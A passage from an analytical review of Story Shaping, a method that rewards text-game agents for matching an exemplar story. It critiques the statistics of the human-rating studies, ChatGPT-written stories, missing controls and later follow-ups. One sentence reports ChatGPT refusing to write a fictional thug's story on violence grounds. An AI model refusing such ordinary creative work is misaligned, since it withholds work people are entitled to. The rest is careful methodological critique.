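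Peng and colleagues mark the *9:05* result as significant at the 5% level and the shopping result at the 1% level, and leave the doctor result unmarked. A stricter calculation gives weaker support for the two marked results. If the raters had chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least as uneven as the seven to one in *9:05*, in either direction, would occur about 7% of the time, and one at least as uneven as the eight to one in the shopping game would occur about 4% of the time.

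The preference is clearer when the three games are combined, with 22 choices for the agents with stories and 5 against. Coin tosses would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. The 36 ratings came from 30 participants, so some people must have rated more than one game, and the true probability is somewhat higher. Even so, the overall preference is unlikely to be luck.

It is less certain that this preference extends to other playthroughs by the same agents. Each pair of transcripts had at least ten raters and each game had only 11 to 13, so there was apparently just one pair per game. More raters would show more reliably how people judge those six transcripts, but not how the agents usually behave.

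The doctor game shows how much the choice of transcripts could matter. Peng and colleagues reproduce a survey page where both transcripts include a visit to the doctor. One player also drinks hot water and takes the prescription, while the other goes straight from the doctor to the drug store. But the agent without a story performed only seven scored acts in 20 games, so it can't have seen the doctor in more than seven of them. If that agent produced the second transcript and people rated this pair, they saw it play unusually well. That might explain why their preference was weakest for the doctor game.

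#### Longer transcripts

The agents with stories also took more steps, which gave them more chances to do something that looked human. The raters may have liked the shower in particular, or they may have preferred any player that did a few domestic things before leaving. Comparing these agents with one that did the same number of unrelated things, such as making coffee and tidying up, could help distinguish between these explanations.

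Raters who found the agent without a story more understandable mentioned that its shorter path was easier to follow. Over the three games, raters chose the agents with stories as more understandable 15 times and the others 14 times. Peng and colleagues conclude that the agents with stories were about as understandable as those without. The ratings are consistent with that, although a sample this small could easily miss a moderate loss in understandability.

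### Recognising a character

For the second study, Peng and colleagues trained KG-A2C agents in the fantasy game on the stories about the thief, the adventurer, the thug and the bum. They recruited another 29 people, told them which character to look for, and showed them two transcripts, one from the agent trained on that character's story and one from an agent trained on a different character's.

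| Character | Chose the right agent | Chose the wrong agent | Couldn't tell | Right choices among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | 58.06% | 19.35% | 22.58% | 75% |
| Adventurer | 62.50% | 15.62% | 21.88% | 80% |
| Thug | 72.73% | 12.12% | 15.15% | 86% |
| Bum | 64.71% | 23.53% | 11.76% | 73% |

Peng and colleagues mark all four results as significant. Every agent won all 20 of its test games. The last column leaves out people who couldn't tell, and guessing would give 50%.

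This is the best-designed of the three studies because both agents had a story and both types of reward, and only the content of the story differed. The result is therefore good evidence that a story's content changes the agent's behavior in ways people can see. In the everyday tasks, it is unclear whether the agent without a story kept the exploration reward, so that reward could explain part of the difference.

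This result also counts against the idea that raters simply prefer longer transcripts. The bum's story requires only one thing and the adventurer's requires eight, so the bum's transcript should often be shorter, yet most raters matched it to the right character.

The task was fairly easy, however. The survey's instructions included advice to choose stealing gold over beating a dragon when the character was a thief. In one printed transcript, the agent examines the watchmaker and hits him, which strongly suggests the thug. The thief had the lowest share of correct answers despite the hint, perhaps because the adventurer also takes gold.

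Only 29 people took part, but the thief's percentages require at least 31 ratings, the adventurer's 32 and the thug's 33. Some participants must have judged the same character more than once, probably against different alternatives, so there are fewer independent opinions than ratings.

Peng and colleagues also devised scores for these characters, with 10 points for each object the thief, adventurer or bum should take and 5 for hitting the watchmaker, but they don't report the results. An agent that armed itself and left without visiting the dungeon would probably still look like an adventurer, so the ratings can't show how much of each story the agents completed.

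### Stories written by ChatGPT

In the third study, ChatGPT wrote the stories, and some of them mention things the games don't contain. Peng and colleagues had it write several stories for each everyday game and picked among them at random, which prevented them from choosing the one that worked best. Another 34 people compared the resulting agents with agents trained without a story.

| Game | Character | Question | With ChatGPT's story | Without | Tie |
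|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *9:05* | None | Common sense | 71.43% | 14.29% | 14.29% |
| Shopping | None | Common sense | 62.50% | 25.00% | 12.50% |
| Fantasy game | Thief | Common sense | 57.14% | 28.57% | 14.29% |
| Fantasy game | Adventurer | Common sense | 83.33% | 16.67% | 0.00% |
| Fantasy game | Thug | Common sense | 64.71% | 11.76% | 23.53% |
| *9:05* | None | Understanding | 57.14% | 42.86% | 0.00% |
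| Shopping | None | Understanding | 37.50% | 25.00% | 37.50% |
| Fantasy game | Thief | Understanding | 42.86% | 28.57% | 28.57% |
| Fantasy game | Adventurer | Understanding | 50.00% | 16.67% | 33.33% |
| Fantasy game | Thug | Understanding | 52.94% | 35.29% | 11.76% |

Peng and colleagues mark every result for common sense as significant except the thief's, but they mark none of the results for understanding as significant. All the agents finished their games.

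The table lists results for the thug, although according to the paper's appendix, ChatGPT would not write a story for a thug because it wasn't allowed to discuss violence. The bum is missing from the table, although the appendix prints a ChatGPT story for him. Most likely someone put the wrong name on the bum's results, though the researchers may instead have used the human-written story for the thug. If the results are the bum's, his agent probably learned from more than the single triple that ChatGPT listed for him, because every route to the Meadow on the map that ChatGPT received would match that triple.

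Peng and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to differences between the story and the game. The results support a modest version of this claim, that a story can contain a few things that aren't in the game and still improve the agent's behaviour, according to most raters. But the study doesn't vary the amount of mismatch, so it doesn't show how much of a story can be missing from the game before the method fails. It also includes no doctor game and no commonsense scores, so the human ratings are the only measure of how the agents behaved.

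The improvement can also be small. In Peng and colleagues' example shopping transcripts, both agents walk to the store, pay the staff and take the clothes. The only difference is that the agent with ChatGPT's story first examines the clothes and tries them on.

These percentages also can't show whether ChatGPT's stories work better than human-written ones. In *9:05*, 71.43% of raters preferred the agent shaped by ChatGPT's story, and 63.63% preferred the one shaped by the human-written story. But different people judged different transcripts, and a single rater accounts for about 7 to 9 percentage points. A direct comparison would have shown raters the two shaped agents side by side.

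### Missing comparisons

Nearly all of these comparisons are with an agent that had no story, so they show that the whole procedure changes behaviour, but not which part is responsible.

#### The wrong triples

Syed shuffled the facts in a knowledge graph and found that most of its benefit disappeared. Peng and colleagues did not run a similar test. Swapping the objects in a story graph might not be very informative, because a triple such as (You, EAT, shower) can never match and the agent would behave much as if it had no story. A better control would reward an equal number of optional acts that aren't in the story. In the shopping game, for example, the agent could be rewarded for buying coffee. If raters liked that agent just as much, it would mean they prefer a player that does more, regardless of the story.

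The persona study comes close to this control, because the wrong agent learned from another character's story. The everyday tasks have no equivalent.

#### The words without the graph

A much simpler program could pick out the important nouns in the story and reward the agent for each one it uses in a successful command. For *9:05*, the list would be "Pop-Tart" and "shower". An agent trained this way would probably match much of the reported commonsense score, since a Pop-Tart has few uses other than being eaten.

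The graph reward should do better than a keyword reward when the verb matters, because a keyword reward could give the thug as much for examining the watchmaker as for hitting him. Comparing the two rewards on that story would test whether triples are worth the extra work, and repeating the comparison on the everyday stories would show how much of the result depends on the graph.

#### A language model that reads the story

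A language model could also play the game with the exemplar story in its prompt. This approach would need no triples, matching or training, and the model could read words such as "only" and "avoid", which Story Shaping has trouble recording.

In the later paper, Zhou and colleagues justify keeping reinforcement learning by arguing that language models are less efficient at searching for the best sequence of actions, but they don't test this on their games. The comparison is feasible. *Learning to Play Like Humans* (2025) compares language-model players with KG-A2C and other trained agents on Jericho games, and *TALES* (2025) reports scores on Jericho games for language models that weren't trained on them. Neither tests whether the model follows an exemplar story.

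The closest evidence on that question comes from Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*. They built three text games with the same structure but different settings: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a theft in a mansion. In each game, the player could read documents, talk to people, run tests or move around. Three language models, including GPT-4o, played with ten personality descriptions in 1,890 sessions.

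The setting affected behaviour far more than the personality did, explaining 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing. Models talked most in the medical game, read most in the computer game and ran the most tests in the crime game. In two of the three games, doing more of that game's most prominent activity tended to go with lower success. A program trained to recognise the personalities in one game identified them in another only 10.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

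Some personality descriptions carried over from one game to another, mainly those whose words corresponded directly to an action, such as a preference for conversation. When Wang and colleagues replaced these words with more abstract ones, the personality's consistency between games fell by 95%.

This suggests that a prompted model would follow the concrete parts of an exemplar story fairly well, such as taking a shower or eating a Pop-Tart, but might have more trouble with a general description such as "refined man". However, a personality description isn't a story about the task, and personalities had strong effects within a single game, so the study can't show how a prompted model would compare with a trained one. Newer models may also behave differently.

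#### Errors along the way

A simple log of how often the trained agent earned each match reward, and whether it had done what the story meant, would help explain the 13 missed acts in the doctor game. If the agent saw the doctor and earned nothing, the matching would be at fault. If it earned the reward whenever it saw the doctor but usually skipped the visit, the reward would probably be too small. Peng and colleagues report neither the matches nor any error rate for the graphs, so their results can't distinguish these two cases.

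### Reusing four characters

The largest later study is the 2024 paper on training several characters. Cui and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn a new role from old ones. They started with four KG-A2C policies, for an adventurer, a thief, a hunter and a hoarder, and kept them fixed. They then added an untrained policy and a small network that selects which policies to rely on in each situation, a design called a mixture of experts.

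At each step, every policy assigns probabilities to the possible actions, and the program multiplies them by that policy's own estimate of the reward to come. The network gives each policy a weight, and the final scores are

(new policy's scores + weighted sum of all the policies' scores) / 2

The old policies therefore guide the agent where they have useful experience, while the new policy learns what they lack.

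Cui and colleagues tested this on four new roles. Two combined behaviours from the old characters, and the other two also required new ones. They ran five training runs for each role and selected the best version of the agent from each run. In 19 of the 20 runs, that version reached the maximum average score of 47 in its test games, after 5,761 to 13,245 training steps. In the remaining run, it reached 34.5.

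They compared the mixture with two alternatives on one role of each type:

- An old policy that continued training on the new role mostly kept collecting the rewards it already knew and found few others.
- A new agent trained from scratch found some rewards near the start but missed those deeper in the map.

Adding four frozen policies with random settings slowed the mixture slightly on the combined role and made little difference on the other role. When Cui and colleagues removed the policies relevant to a role, the mixture did much worse because the remaining policies kept steering it back towards their own behaviour.

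These results support reusing trained policies, but they add little evidence about the match reward itself, because all the agents, including those trained from scratch, learned from the same type of reward. People may also have written or edited the rewards by hand.

The four original policies had 23 rewarded behaviours between them, and Cui and colleagues mark only one, getting the hunter's bow, as never achieved. This is encouraging for rewards based on separate acts. In the story, however, the hunter gets the bow from the armoury before setting off, and later shoots the frog. Hitting the frog was not marked as a failure, so the game apparently lets a hunter without a bow kill it. The agent could therefore skip getting the bow and still collect its other rewards.

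When the mixture's network found a reward by following one old policy, it relied on that policy more and could end up ignoring others whose rewards came later. Cui and colleagues had to add random actions and an extra penalty for overconfidence to keep it exploring. The single-story agents didn't need these additions, but the mixture's need for them suggests that a longer story with widely spaced rewards would be harder to learn.

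### Replications and successors

The published evidence on Story Shaping's match reward comes from the Georgia Tech group that developed it. No other group appears to have published a replication, and no direct successor seems to have come out in 2025 or 2026.

In one of the group's follow-ups, Zhou and colleagues reused the basic mechanism with a graph from a ChatGPT conversation as the target, training agents on three new games for 100,000 steps each. They report that the agents with the graph learned faster in all three games, but they plot the results for only one. In that game, the agent's average score dropped after about 30,000 steps and then recovered.

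This result supports using matching triples as a reward, but for a different purpose. The graph listed what the player needed to win, so it helped the agent find a solution that the game already rewarded. The experiment didn't test whether an agent can learn to do a task in a particular way, and again the only comparison was with an agent that had no graph.

Recent work that combines stories with reinforcement learning has mostly turned to improving writing. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) studies how to rewrite a story after its events change. In one example, a school trip to Paris becomes a fatal plane crash, but a model that learned only from examples still has the girl visiting museums after her death. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes a method of this type in which a language model scores each retelling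 against a theory of how stories move between stable and disturbed situations, and the writing model learns from those scores. This method has no game or agent, so the reward depends only on the text.
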